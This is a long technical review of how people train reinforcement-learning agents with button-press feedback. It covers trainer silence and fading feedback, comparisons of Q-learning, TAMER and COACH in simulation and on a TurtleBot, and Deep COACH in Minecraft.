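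Compared with the control group, people who saw a chart of the agent's performance trained for about 2.2 times as long and pressed the feedback keys about 1.7 times as often. Those who saw a chart of its uncertainty trained for about 1.3 times as long and pressed the keys about 3.9 times as often. Feedback declined over time in all the groups, but much more slowly among people who saw the uncertainty chart.

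An on-screen display can't make people less tired, so fatigue cannot fully explain why feedback fades. But a display could make training less boring or show people that there was still work to do. Li and colleagues suspect that trainers who saw the uncertainty chart were partly trying to shrink its bars, which any feedback would do, good or bad.

The agents' results are consistent with that. After training, agents cleared an average of 1,242 lines a game in the performance group, 927 in the control group and 645 in the uncertainty group. The differences were not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the group with the most feedback trained the best agents.

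The study also shows that the size of the drop in feedback depends on whether it is measured per move or per minute. People who saw the agent's performance gave only about a third as much feedback per move as the control group, but about three quarters as much per minute. Trainers could set the speed of the game, and this group ran it much faster, watching about 5.7 times as many moves as the control group. The per-move figure therefore exaggerates how much feedback faded and how long trainers watched in silence.

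### What silence means

A trainer's silence is ambiguous even before feedback starts to fade. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues sorted trainers by whether they usually responded to correct actions, incorrect actions, both, or neither. Silence suggests a mistake if the trainer mostly rewards, and approval if the trainer mostly punishes. If the trainer usually responds to both correct and incorrect actions, an occasional silence conveys little.

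The trainer's background gives some clue to which of these applies. In the first of their three studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to reward correct actions and ignore mistakes. The agent's appearance seemed to matter less. When other participants trained a dog or a robot, their strategies did not differ significantly, and neither did those of people who trained a snake or an arrow.

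Fading makes silence more ambiguous because its meaning can change during training. Suppose a trainer at first stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones. A learner that knows these rates and is 99% sure an action is correct will conclude after three silences in a row that the action is probably wrong. If the trainer has simply stopped praising a step the learner has mastered, successful teaching will have led the learner to reject a correct action.

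Loftin and colleagues rarely saw trainers stop rewarding correct actions as training went on. In the first study, 135 training sessions began with the trainer rewarding most correct actions, and only 4 of those ended with the trainer silent after most correct actions. But the sessions were short, and participants could end them by pressing a button when they thought the agent was fully trained, so a satisfied trainer had no need to go silent. Long silences are more likely when training has no clear end, as with Cobot.

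More commonly, trainers began to punish. Of 64 sessions that began with reward for correct actions and silence after mistakes, 10 ended with both reward and punishment, and the change often coincided with better performance by the agent. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been protecting a behaviour the agent had already learned. The advantage model also predicts a change in this direction. When the novice dog in the garden walks through the flowers, the predicted feedback is only −0.52, which a trainer might not bother to give, but by the intermediate stage it is −8.60.

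Whether fading harms the learner depends on how the learner uses praise. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor no longer reads his work. If Allen wrote that way only to earn praise, the habit would fade once it stopped (behavioural extinction). If he took the praise as information about good writing, he would have no reason to change. A trainer who expects the learner to remember that information can therefore safely stop repeating it.

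That suggests feedback may also fade because the trainer has already made the point. The model of communicative feedback that Ho and colleagues tested in 2015 doesn't include this effect. In their model, a correct action earns praise no matter how often the learner has taken it before. They acknowledged that the model did not fully explain why praise diminished, and suggested adding the trainer's beliefs about what the learner already knows.

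Too much praise can even give human learners the wrong impression. Ho and colleagues (2019) describe research by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how people react to a teacher's comments. When people thought the teacher didn't know their ability, they took praise well and criticism badly. When they thought the teacher did know it, the reverse was true, presumably because praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher expects little of them. In that situation, silence may be more encouraging than praise.

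### Letting a trained agent relapse

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by letting a trained agent get worse again. The table shows what each one predicts if the expert dog in the garden suddenly goes back to trampling the flowers nine times out of ten. The numbers in the first row come from the advantage model.

| Why feedback faded | First lapse | Criticism once the lapse is a habit | Praise for the short path after the relapse |
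|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's usual behaviour improved | Very harsh (−9.84) | Almost disappears (−0.52) | Returns (from 0.16 to 9.48) |
| The trainer got tired | Little or none | Little or none | Stays low |
| The dog was good enough | Little or none | Returns and continues | Returns |
| The trainer was weaning the dog | The usual scolding | Continues in full | Returns |

If feedback returns, that is evidence against fatigue, although a sudden change might also regain a bored trainer's attention. It would not establish the advantage model, because trainers who were satisfied or were weaning the dog off feedback would also start teaching again. A better test of the model is whether criticism weakens as the mistake becomes a habit again. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since people in the dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues criticised a detour that their dog had taken every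 time.

The experiment would need a comparison group whose dog stayed perfect for the same length of time, to rule out longer training as the cause of any change in feedback. Another group could get a new, untrained dog when the main group's dog relapsed. If people gave the new dog plenty of feedback, they had not been too tired to respond to the old one. Trainers should also be free to skip a response or choose its strength, so that the researchers could tell weaker praise from less frequent praise.

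Ho and colleagues have already collected data from a simple version of this test. In their longer experiment, the dog relapsed on day 13, the day after it walked the loop, and its script made it exactly as unreliable as on day 3. Their analysis of praise covers only days 2 to 12. If praise depends on the learner's policy, correct steps on day 13 should have received more praise than on day 12, though perhaps less than on day 3, because one bad day may not outweigh a week of perfect ones. If people were just getting tired, praise should have stayed low.

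## Comparisons with other algorithms, in simulation and on a robot

A trainer's silence can mean many things, but a learning program must either count it as a number or ignore it. Suppose the learner assigns a step a value of 1, and the trainer stops responding to it. The table shows what happens to that value over three steps without feedback at a learning rate of 0.2.

| Algorithm | After one | After two | After three |
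|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, with nothing of value to follow | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| TAMER, if it counts silence as a score of 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| TAMER, if it skips silence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| COACH | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the action value for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the feedback f plus the discounted value of the best next action:

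Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[f + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here silence (f = 0) counts as a reward of zero. This does no harm when the behaviour leads to something good, because the value of the next step keeps the estimate up. When nothing follows, each silence cuts the estimate by a fifth, and the fourth takes it below an alternative's value of 0.5. The learner then abandons the behaviour, even if the trainer went quiet only because they were happy with it.

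COACH multiplies its update by the feedback, so zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this an advantage because it protects what the agent has already learned. However, COACH learns nothing from a trainer's silence, even when the trainer means it as disapproval.

The sources disagree about how TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback, treats a signal of zero. MacGlashan and colleagues write that it "does not treat zero reward as special". But Knox and Stone (2008), who introduced the algorithm in *TAMER*, say that zero is not feedback, and their program skips the update when the signal is zero. Shah and colleagues list this version in their comparison.

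Both descriptions are accurate for some version of TAMER. Knox and Stone (2014) used both versions in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In their grid-world experiments, every action started with a label of 0, and the program learned from every action whether or not the trainer responded. In their analysis of a driving task, it learned only from actions that had received feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues do not say which version they ran on their robot.

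Whether an algorithm learns from silence matters once trainers stop giving feedback. In the 2009 Tetris experiment by Knox and Stone, most trainers gave no more feedback after the fifth game because they thought the agent couldn't improve further. That version ignored silence, so most agents kept the policy they had. A version that learned from every silence would have kept lowering its predictions for moves its trainer had approved.

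### Three algorithms and three simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH in a larger version of the grid from their dog experiment, 8 cells wide and 5 high. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the corner at the other end of the same edge, where it received a reward of +5. Each of the six cells between the two corners gave a reward of −1, and the shortest route that avoided them took nine steps.

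A program played the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback:

- Task feedback was the task's own reward: +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell and 0 for everything else.
- Action feedback was also +5 at the goal and −1 for a forbidden cell, but it added +1 whenever the agent's choice matched an optimal policy.
- Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each action under the learner's current policy, worked out from the task's rewards.

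Each algorithm ran 99 times with each kind of feedback. The researchers cut off episodes at 1,000 steps and plotted the median number of steps to the goal.

| | Task feedback | Action feedback | Improvement feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned the task | Avoided the goal | Poor for most of training; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Best, by a small margin | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved |
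| COACH, without traces | Poor | Good | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. This is reassuring about the programs but not very informative, and MacGlashan and colleagues say that improvement feedback suits COACH very well. The results for mismatched feedback are more useful. COACH did nearly as well as TAMER on action feedback, which does not depend on the learner's policy, while TAMER often failed on improvement feedback. This is a reason to prefer COACH if we don't know which kind of feedback a trainer will give.

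Comparing medians misses much of the difference between TAMER and COACH, because a median over 99 runs can be good even if 49 of them fail. Under improvement feedback, TAMER's median was close to COACH's after about ten episodes, but in 29% of TAMER's runs the agent timed out in all 100 episodes.

COACH did poorly on task feedback because, without an eligibility trace, feedback affects only the action it follows. The +5 at the goal therefore strengthens the last step and none of the eight before it. In a further experiment, the researchers added a trace with λ = 0.9, which on the nine-step route gives the first step 43% (0.9⁸) as much credit as the last. COACH then learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

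MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH learns robustly from several kinds of feedback. But they report results for the version with a trace only under task feedback, where the version without a trace did badly. Since traces also accumulate any surplus praise, it would help to know whether a single setting can handle all three trainers.

### Why Q-learning avoided the goal

Under action feedback, an agent one step from the goal can finish and collect 5, or it can step back for 0, forward for 1, back for 0 and so on. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the Q-learner used, pacing back and forth is worth

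0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … ≈ 50

so a program that maximises total reward should never finish. This is a positive reward cycle, and how tempting it is depends on the discount factor. By the same sum, finishing becomes the better choice when γ is below about 0.9. The researchers tried a handful of settings and kept the best, but they don't list the ones they rejected.

Feedback from real trainers causes the same problem. Knox and Stone individually modelled the feedback of 19 people who had trained a TAMER agent to drive a simulated car out of a valley, then had a reward-maximising program learn from each model. With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. When γ was low, the same models produced much better driving.

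Those trainers had been teaching an agent that maximized only immediate feedback, so they had no reason to guard against loops. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who taught an agent to cross a grid of 30 cells. Each agent used one of five discount factors while its trainer watched, so the trainer could adapt. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one loop with net praise. One trainer noticed that the robot hardly responded to reward and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

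Changing the task helped more than changing the trainers. In another experiment, the agent returned to the start when it reached the goal and the task continued, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1. Q-learning's failure in the simulation therefore reflects a real hazard of treating praise as reward, but that hazard depends on the episode ending at the goal.

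### Why exact advantages favoured COACH

The results for improvement feedback depend a good deal on how each program chose its actions. An action's advantage equals the amount by which its value exceeds the average value of the alternatives, multiplied by 1 − π, the chance that the learner would have done something else. The Q-learner always took the action with the highest estimate and broke ties at random. When there was no tie, the top action's probability was 1, so its advantage was zero.

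The simulated trainer therefore gave the Q-learner feedback only where two or more actions were tied. If the first action it tried in a cell earned a positive score, that action became its only choice there, and the trainer gave no more feedback on it. After that, the action's estimated value changed only in response to the values of later steps, so it's not surprising that the program did poorly.

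TAMER chose at random among the four possible moves one time in five, so it took its top-rated move with probability 0.85. The trainer's feedback on that move was therefore only 15% of the difference between its value and the average value of the other moves, and a bad top-rated move received only mild criticism. COACH began with all four moves equally likely, which made the feedback 75% of that difference, and it gradually shifted towards better moves.

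TAMER was also not quite TAMER. The real algorithm compares the feedback with its prediction and corrects the error:

R(s,a) ← R(s,a) + α[f − R(s,a)]

The version in the grid just added the feedback to a running total:

R(s,a) ← R(s,a) + αf

This simplification had mixed effects. With a running total, the learner is slow to drop a behaviour that used to be an improvement. Suppose that at the fork in the garden the novice dog takes the detour ten times and earns 3.48 each time, and the trainer then starts giving it −4.60. At a learning rate of 0.2, the running total reaches 6.96 and falls below zero after eight criticisms, while the real algorithm's prediction reaches only 3.11 and falls below zero after three. But praise, however faint, never lowers a running total, whereas it can lower a prediction.

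The running total is also the update COACH used on the robot, if we leave out the traces and give each action in each state its own preference. In the grid, COACH used the original update, but with exact advantages the two updates agree on average. So under improvement feedback, "TAMER" and COACH differed mainly in their learning rates (0.2 against 0.05) and their rules for choosing actions. Running the grid's TAMER with COACH's softmax rule would show how much of the 29% failure rate came from the way TAMER chose actions.

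The simulated trainer needed the learner's action probabilities, the rewards and the layout of the grid to supply these exact advantages, and it had to recalculate every value whenever the policy changed. It responded immediately after every step and never made a mistake. A trainer like this can show whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold and which algorithms fail when theirs don't, but not whether people give such feedback. In the dog experiment, people criticised a step whose advantage was zero, which none of the simulated trainers did.

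### A second grid with different results

Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison in a 10 by 10 grid, with E-COACH in place of COACH. They ran each algorithm ten times for 150 episodes under the three kinds of feedback that their proofs cover (rewards, labels for correct actions and exact advantages) and plotted the average reward. E-COACH and Q-learning did well under all three, while TAMER did badly with rewards and had difficulty with advantages.

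Q-learning's success with advantage feedback seems to contradict the earlier result. Shah and colleagues do not prove that it should work. The feedback depends on the learner's policy and also changes it, so the two have to converge together. Shah and colleagues suggest that gradually lowering the learning rate might help. Exploration could also explain the difference, because a Q-learner that sometimes tries other actions receives real feedback on them, whereas the learner in the earlier grid mostly received zeros, but Shah and colleagues do not describe their exploration rule.

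Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If Q-learning failed in 14% of runs, as it did in the earlier grid, ten runs would include no failures about 22% of the time.

Q-learning's success with labels is harder to explain. The argument that it should learn the target policy assumes that the task never ends, as does their proof for E-COACH. If the task ends at the goal, an agent with a discount factor above about 0.62 earns a higher return by pacing in front of the goal than by finishing. An agent would finish if it discounted future feedback heavily or if feedback continued after the goal.

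The two papers also differ on TAMER, partly because Shah and colleagues write that MacGlashan and colleagues found it did well with advantage feedback. That description fits the median curve after the tenth episode but not the 29% of runs that never improved. Shah and colleagues' own result, in which TAMER struggled, is closer to the earlier finding than they suggest.

Shah and colleagues think TAMER should in theory cope if it can keep up with the changing feedback, because the action with the highest advantage is always optimal. That claim is too strong, since a dog that always wanders off the short path does better on the detour, even if the short path is optimal. Repeatedly switching to the highest-advantage action does lead to the best policy, but only if all the advantages are up to date.

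Some of TAMER's predictions are out of date, because each piece of feedback corrects only the prediction for what the agent has just done. Suppose the dog learned as a novice that the detour earns 3.48 and hasn't taken it since. It has now mastered the short path, and praise for that has shrunk to 0.16. If the prediction for the short path falls with the praise, TAMER will rate the detour higher and the dog will go back to it. The trainer's criticism will then correct the old prediction, so the relapse is temporary.

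### Five behaviours on a robot

Simulated trainers leave out delay, mistakes and the limits of a camera. MacGlashan and colleagues included all three when they trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a Kinect camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward or backward, turn clockwise or counterclockwise, or do nothing. One of the co-authors did all the training with a Nintendo Wii controller.

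The robot's world consisted of a pink ball that the trainer could move and a fixed cylinder with an orange top. The program detected the two colours in the camera image and used each to make a coarse map of where the object was and roughly how near. Each action's preference was a weighted sum of these features plus a term for the action itself. The trainer couldn't see the features, so they had to judge the robot by its movements alone.

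| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach a distant ball, back away from a near one | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from a near ball, turn away from a distant one | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder, taught by way of the ball | Learned | Failed |

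With COACH, each of the five behaviours took less than two minutes to train and test, and all used the same settings. The trainer gave larger rewards for larger improvements and praised the robot less for what it had mastered, which let them focus on what still needed work.

The trainer taught the first three behaviours directly and built the other two from simpler ones. For "alternate", the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, and separately learned to do the same with the cylinder. When the trainer put both objects in view, the robot was supposed to turn away from one, see the other and go to it, which it did with COACH. With TAMER, the robot lost some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course on the way back.

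MacGlashan and colleagues say that TAMER tended to forget in this way throughout the study, and that the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback after teaching something new. This repetition was enough for the three simpler behaviours.

These are qualitative results from one trainer, who helped write the paper. The paper gives no training times for TAMER and no count of failed attempts with either algorithm. The trainer also used diminishing praise throughout, a strategy that suits COACH and works against TAMER. A fairer comparison would let trainers teach with each algorithm in whatever way works best, without knowing which one they are using.

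TAMER had already done well on a different robot. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe how Knox taught five behaviours to Nexi, a mobile robot with a humanlike upper body. The behaviours included following a marker, stopping at a conversational distance from it, and throwing a "tantrum" when someone took the marker away. Active training took between 4.7 and 27.3 minutes per behaviour.

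Nexi took much longer to train than the TurtleBot's two minutes, but it made a decision only every 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. It learned its quickest behaviour in fewer than 200 decisions, while a TurtleBot makes about 3,600 in two minutes. Nexi also had an easier perception task, since a motion-capture system gave it the marker's distance and direction. Most of its failed sessions happened because the marker left the cameras' range without the trainer knowing. After Knox and colleagues added an alarm for this, Nexi learned the remaining four behaviours one after another.

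The two TAMER programs also stored what they learned differently. Nexi's TAMER predicted feedback from the most similar past situations, so experience in one place had little effect on predictions elsewhere. The TurtleBot's TAMER used one set of weights per action for every situation, so correcting a prediction about the cylinder could change a prediction about the ball. These shared weights may have caused some of the forgetting, but they can't fully explain it, because COACH used the same features without the same problem.

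*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* points out that nobody had shown how COACH compares with other TAMER variants that add an actor-critic or combine human feedback with the task's reward.

### Training with a lure

Animal trainers use a lure to get a behaviour that the animal is unlikely to produce soon on its own. They first teach the animal to follow an object, then use it to lead the animal through the new behaviour, reward the animal, and later remove the object. The TurtleBot's trainer used a ball as the lure. Once the robot followed the ball reliably, the trainer used it to turn the robot towards the cylinder, lead it there and bring it to a stop, and pressed the +4 button. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

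This worked because COACH's slow eligibility trace keeps a record of actions going back minutes. The cylinder was often in view while the robot followed the ball, so the trace for each action contained the features of both objects, and the +4 strengthened the link between the action and each object. Once the ball was gone, the cylinder's features were enough to produce the same movements.

TAMER could not do this. It spread each piece of feedback over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, about 18 actions at the rate this robot acts. A +4 at the end of the walk therefore taught it about stopping at the cylinder but almost nothing about getting there. MacGlashan and colleagues write in an earlier version of their paper that they expected this failure.

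The lure test compares how far back in time each algorithm can apply feedback, which has little to do with whether people judge actions against the learner's policy. A version of TAMER with longer memory might have passed, and COACH with only its fast trace would probably have failed. TAMER should also be able to learn to approach a cylinder if the trainer gives feedback along the way, since it learned to approach a ball that way.

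### How praise made TAMER unlearn

The forgetting is better evidence about how an algorithm should interpret feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a small test to isolate the forgetting. They wanted the robot to stay still when it saw the ball and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. They used many rapid rewards, which added up to a strong signal, to teach it to stay, and then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. After they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

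Some invented numbers show how this can happen. With both objects in view, suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 2 for moving forward, so it stays. The trainer gives a single reward of 1. TAMER had expected 5, so the error is 1 − 5 = −4. At a learning rate of 0.8, the new prediction for staying is

5 + 0.8 × (−4) = 1.8

which is less than 2, and the robot moves forward. The trainer meant "yes, keep doing that", but the program took it as a disappointing score.

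A lower learning rate only delays this. At a rate of 0.2, the seventh such reward brings the prediction below 2. With COACH, a reward for staying raises the preference for staying, whatever rewards came before. The simplified TAMER in the grid world would also have avoided this problem, because it adds each reward to a total, and adding a positive number can't lower the total. The paper's simulation therefore could not have produced the most vivid example the paper gives of TAMER's weakness.

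Skipping zeros would not have helped either, since the reward was 1. When MacGlashan and colleagues say that TAMER gives zero no special meaning, they probably mean that praise and criticism differ only in amount on its scale, so weak praise can have the effect of criticism. A TAMER that skips zeros would have kept staying if the trainer had given no feedback. With such a program, it's safer to stop praising a mastered action than to praise it less and less.

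People don't reliably do that. In the longer dog-training experiment by Ho and colleagues, average praise for a correct step fell by about half but did not stop. If TAMER's predictions fell with it, the agent could switch from a correct step to an alternative whose prediction dated from when the trainer was more generous.

The robot test shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers chose a strong signal followed by a weak one to produce it. Knox and Stone reported the opposite in Tetris. Among the programs that learned to predict rewards or values, only theirs clearly didn't unlearn after its peak. They added that this result relied on training by one of the authors, because most of their participants had stopped giving feedback once the agent played well enough. Because those participants stopped completely, their results can't show whether weaker praise would have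 harmed the agent's performance.

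## Deep COACH and later neural-network methods

In the COACH paper, a program picked out the ball and the cylinder by colour for the TurtleBot. Arumugam and colleagues wanted to train an agent in the video game Minecraft from raw images, each 84 by 84 pixels with three colour channels, or 21,168 numbers. A neural network can learn which of these numbers matter, but it usually needs far more examples than a person could supply by pressing a button. Their 2019 algorithm, Deep COACH, still treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, but it adds several techniques for learning more from each button press.

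### What Deep COACH adds

The first technique trains image processing separately from action selection. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 10,000 pictures collected by an agent that moved at random. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers (here 100) and then tries to rebuild the picture from the list. The researchers kept only the compressing half, called the encoder, and froze its weights. They then added a small network, with no more than 30 units in a hidden layer, that turns the 100 numbers into probabilities for moving forward, rotating left and rotating right.

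Feedback changes only the small network, which has at most a few thousand parameters. Freezing the encoder also protects it from forgetting, and the same encoder can be used for other tasks in the same world. But the encoder learns what helps it reconstruct an image, which may not be what the trainer cares about, so it could lose a small but important object. This was less of a risk in a room whose only landmark was a gold block.

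The second technique is replay. Basic COACH uses each piece of feedback once, but Deep COACH stores it with the actions that led up to it, in a "window" of up to ten steps that ends with the trainer's response. At every step of the game, the program draws 16 stored windows at random and learns from them again.

By the time Deep COACH replays a stored window, the policy has changed. Deep COACH therefore multiplies each stored action's contribution by an importance weight, which is the action's probability under the current network divided by its probability when the action was taken.

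The third technique keeps the agent from assigning too much probability to one action. Arumugam and colleagues worried that trainers would get frustrated if their feedback had no visible effect, and would give up if they had to repeat it many times. Suppose an agent has three actions, and the most likely has a probability of 0.40 and the next 0.35. With the basic COACH update and a learning rate of 0.3, a single criticism of the most likely action changes which action is most likely. If the probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it takes about 120 criticisms, because the update shrinks as the probability approaches one.

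Deep COACH avoids this by rewarding the policy for its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, with a high coefficient of 1.5. If the memory held only recent praise for one action in one state, and each window contained only that action, the entropy term would cap the action's probability at about 0.60. The agent would still choose that action every time in that state, because Deep COACH always takes the most probable action.

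### One update, step by step

Suppose the gold block is slightly to the agent's right. The network assigns a probability of 0.40 to rotating left, 0.35 to moving forward and 0.25 to rotating right.

1. The agent takes the most probable action and rotates left, away from the block. The program records the picture, the action and the probability of 0.40.
2. One step later the trainer presses the button for −1. The program allows for a reaction time of one step, so it assigns the criticism to the rotation. It then closes the window and stores it.
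3. Some time afterwards the program draws this window from memory. The network has changed, and in the same state it now gives the three actions probabilities of 0.36, 0.37 and 0.27. The importance weight is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9.
4. As in basic COACH, the gradient for the chosen action's preference is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and for the other two it is −0.37 and −0.27. Multiplying by the weight and by the feedback of −1 gives −0.576 for rotating left, +0.333 for moving forward and +0.243 for rotating right.
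5. Earlier actions in the window go through the same calculation, but their share of the criticism falls by a factor of 0.35 with each step back.
6. The program averages the results for all 16 windows, adds the entropy term for the state the agent is in now, and adjusts the small network.

The factor of 0.35 makes this an eligibility trace that decays much faster than the robot's. The action before the criticised one gets 35% as much blame, the one before that 12%, and the next 4%. A window can hold ten actions, but only the last three or so make much difference.

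### Old feedback about an older policy

The importance weight adjusts for how often the current network would take an action, but not for how the trainer would now judge it. If feedback compares an action with the learner's current behaviour, as COACH assumes, then stored feedback compares it with behaviour that may have since changed.

As a novice, the dog at the fork in the garden took the detour 8% of the time, and an advantage trainer praised it for doing so. At the intermediate stage, when the dog takes the detour 15% of the time, the same trainer would criticise it for that choice. Replay reuses the old praise with a weight of 0.15 / 0.08 ≈ 1.9, so praise that is now wrong counts almost double.

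Surprisingly, this need not matter. The table shows the average push on the intermediate dog's preference for the detour, before multiplying by the learning rate. It assumes the novice chose its routes at random according to its probabilities and each route's value has not changed.

| What the trainer's signal records | Fresh feedback | Feedback replayed from the novice stage |
|---|---|---|
| The full advantage | −0.69 | −0.69 |
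| Only its sign, +1 or −1 | −0.24 | +0.015 |

With full advantages, old feedback is too high by the same amount for every route, and the importance weights cancel that surplus. The novice dog earned praise for the detour but much more for the short path, so the old feedback still ranks the routes correctly. If the signal is only +1 or −1, both routes have the same stored score, and the old praise pushes the dog slightly towards the detour.

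Deep COACH's trainers could give only +1 or −1, so the algorithm is in the second row. Its memory also has no size limit, and the program draws most often on the oldest feedback, which trainers gave when the policy was least competent. If a trainer gives 80 responses, evenly spaced over 500 steps, the program will draw the first response about 500 times and the last about once, because the first has been in memory longer and there were few others to draw at the start.

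### Greedy actions and the missing alternatives

The cancellation in the first row also depends on the novice having tried all three routes in the recorded proportions, which an agent that always takes its most probable action does not do. In the Minecraft example, the program recorded a probability of 0.40 for rotating left, but the agent was certain to rotate left. Until criticism made another action the most probable, the memory for that state would contain no examples of moving forward or rotating right.

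Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their update requires random choices. They defend the greedy rule on the grounds that people cannot give good feedback on behaviour they cannot interpret, and they argue that the update still captures "the spirit" of the change they want. Under this rule, however, a constant offset in the feedback is no longer harmless. If a trainer praises everything a little, the agent has nothing in memory to indicate that the alternatives would have earned more, so it settles on whatever it did first.

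Greedy action selection also makes it unclear what the trainer could be comparing the agent's action with. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, so a trainer who gave exact advantages for the behaviour on screen would never give any feedback. To give useful feedback, the trainer has to compare the action with something else, such as what the agent did earlier or what the trainer wants it to do.

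### The Minecraft tests

Both tests took place in a room ten squares by ten with the gold block in the centre. In goal navigation, the agent started at a random place and had up to 200 steps to reach the block. In perimeter patrol, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. The researchers ran five trials of goal navigation and three of perimeter patrol. Two of the paper's authors did all the training. They did a warm-up run before each recorded one and left several hours between trials.

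"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" compares Deep COACH with the original COACH and with Deep TAMER, a 2017 version of TAMER that uses a neural network to predict the trainer's feedback.

| | Goal navigation | Perimeter patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Reached the block consistently after a few episodes | Circled the room, with brief lapses |
| Deep TAMER | Reached the block consistently after a few episodes | Circled more slowly, with frequent stops |
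| COACH | Completed some episodes but did not learn to reach the block reliably | No regular pattern |

Deep COACH learned each task from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback in 10 to 15 minutes. The patrol sessions lasted 500 steps, so the trainers responded to fewer than one step in five. (The paper describes a step as just over a second in one place and a quarter of a second in another. Only the longer figure fits the training times.)

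COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever feedback it received. Arumugam and colleagues suspect the cause was mapping a large input directly to a few actions. Another likely cause is that updates shrink when an action is nearly certain, which would also affect a neural network without the entropy term.

Deep COACH worked better than COACH in this room, but the comparison does not show which of its changes were responsible. COACH used the same frozen encoder but had a simpler policy, no replay and no entropy term, and the researchers did not test these differences separately. They also gave COACH the same learning rate and trace decay as Deep COACH, which may not have suited it.

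Deep TAMER needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed at all. It learned from its memory only once every ten steps, while Deep COACH did so at every step, which may explain some of the delay. In the patrol task it sometimes alternated between rotating left and right. The researchers attribute this to Deep TAMER spreading each piece of feedback over up to two seconds of behaviour, so that praise for one rotation could also be credited to the opposite one.

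Deep COACH and Deep TAMER agents both sometimes lost behavior they had learned. Late in the patrol task, the Deep COACH agent occasionally cut through the middle of the room, and the researchers attribute this to a few bad updates from replay. The agent usually recovered after several more updates, whereas in some Deep TAMER trials the loss was permanent. Outdated feedback could cause such lapses, but so could ordinary forgetting, because the network uses the same parameters for different states.

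*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* points out that there were few test environments and no comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning. Arumugam and colleagues did not claim that most users would succeed, and they left a study with inexperienced trainers to future work.

### Mostly criticism, then silence

The trainers began with a run of criticism and gave more negative signals than positive ones. They gave less feedback as the agent improved. In the patrol task, they briefly gave more when the agent lapsed, then almost none once it was walking the perimeter correctly.

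This is a clear example of feedback extinction. The brief rise suggests that the trainers had stopped because the agent no longer needed them, since tired trainers would probably have let the lapses pass. But the trainers were two researchers who believed that feedback depends on the learner's policy and knew that COACH assumes diminishing praise, so they had good reason to train this way, whether or not they noticed it. The pattern shows that experts can train an agent successfully while giving less and less feedback, but not that other people would do the same.

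Arumugam and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that feedback is policy-dependent. But a trainer with a fixed standard would also criticise less as mistakes became rarer, so button counts cannot show whether the trainer's standard stayed fixed or rose.

The decline in feedback does not depend on how COACH learns, because the trainers also gave less feedback to Deep TAMER as its sessions went on, and Deep TAMER treats feedback as a fixed quantity to predict.

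The early criticism is consistent with the advantage model's prediction that feedback averages zero, because these trainers could give only the sign of their feedback, and a sign-only trainer would mostly criticise a novice. But the same trainer would later praise nearly everything an expert did, whereas these trainers fell silent. A minimum size below which the trainer does not respond could explain that silence. With a minimum of 1, however, the novice's habitual mistake, at −0.52, would also draw no response, and the trainer would start by giving only praise. If the dog began by choosing at random, praise and criticism would be equally common.

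A trainer who compared each action with the best one would fit the overall pattern better, though that would leave the praise unexplained.

The algorithm may also have encouraged criticism. When an agent always takes its most probable action, praise mainly confirms what it already does, and criticism is the direct way to make it try something else. The two trainers had designed the agent, so they would have known this. But this way of choosing actions cannot be the whole explanation, because the TAMER agents in the Tetris studies by Knox and colleagues also took the action they rated highest, and the students who trained them gave more praise than criticism.

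### Methods from 2024 to 2026

Later researchers have applied human feedback to harder tasks and, in some cases, tested it with many more people. None of the four methods below models a person's feedback as a comparison with the learner's current policy, but two of them deal with feedback's dependence on that policy in other ways.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the buttons with a continuous on-screen scale. The trainer moves the mouse pointer up and down the scale while watching, so the program receives a rating at every step. GUIDE adds this rating to the game's own reward and passes the total to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A second network learns to predict the rating from the state and the action, and it supplies the ratings when the person leaves.

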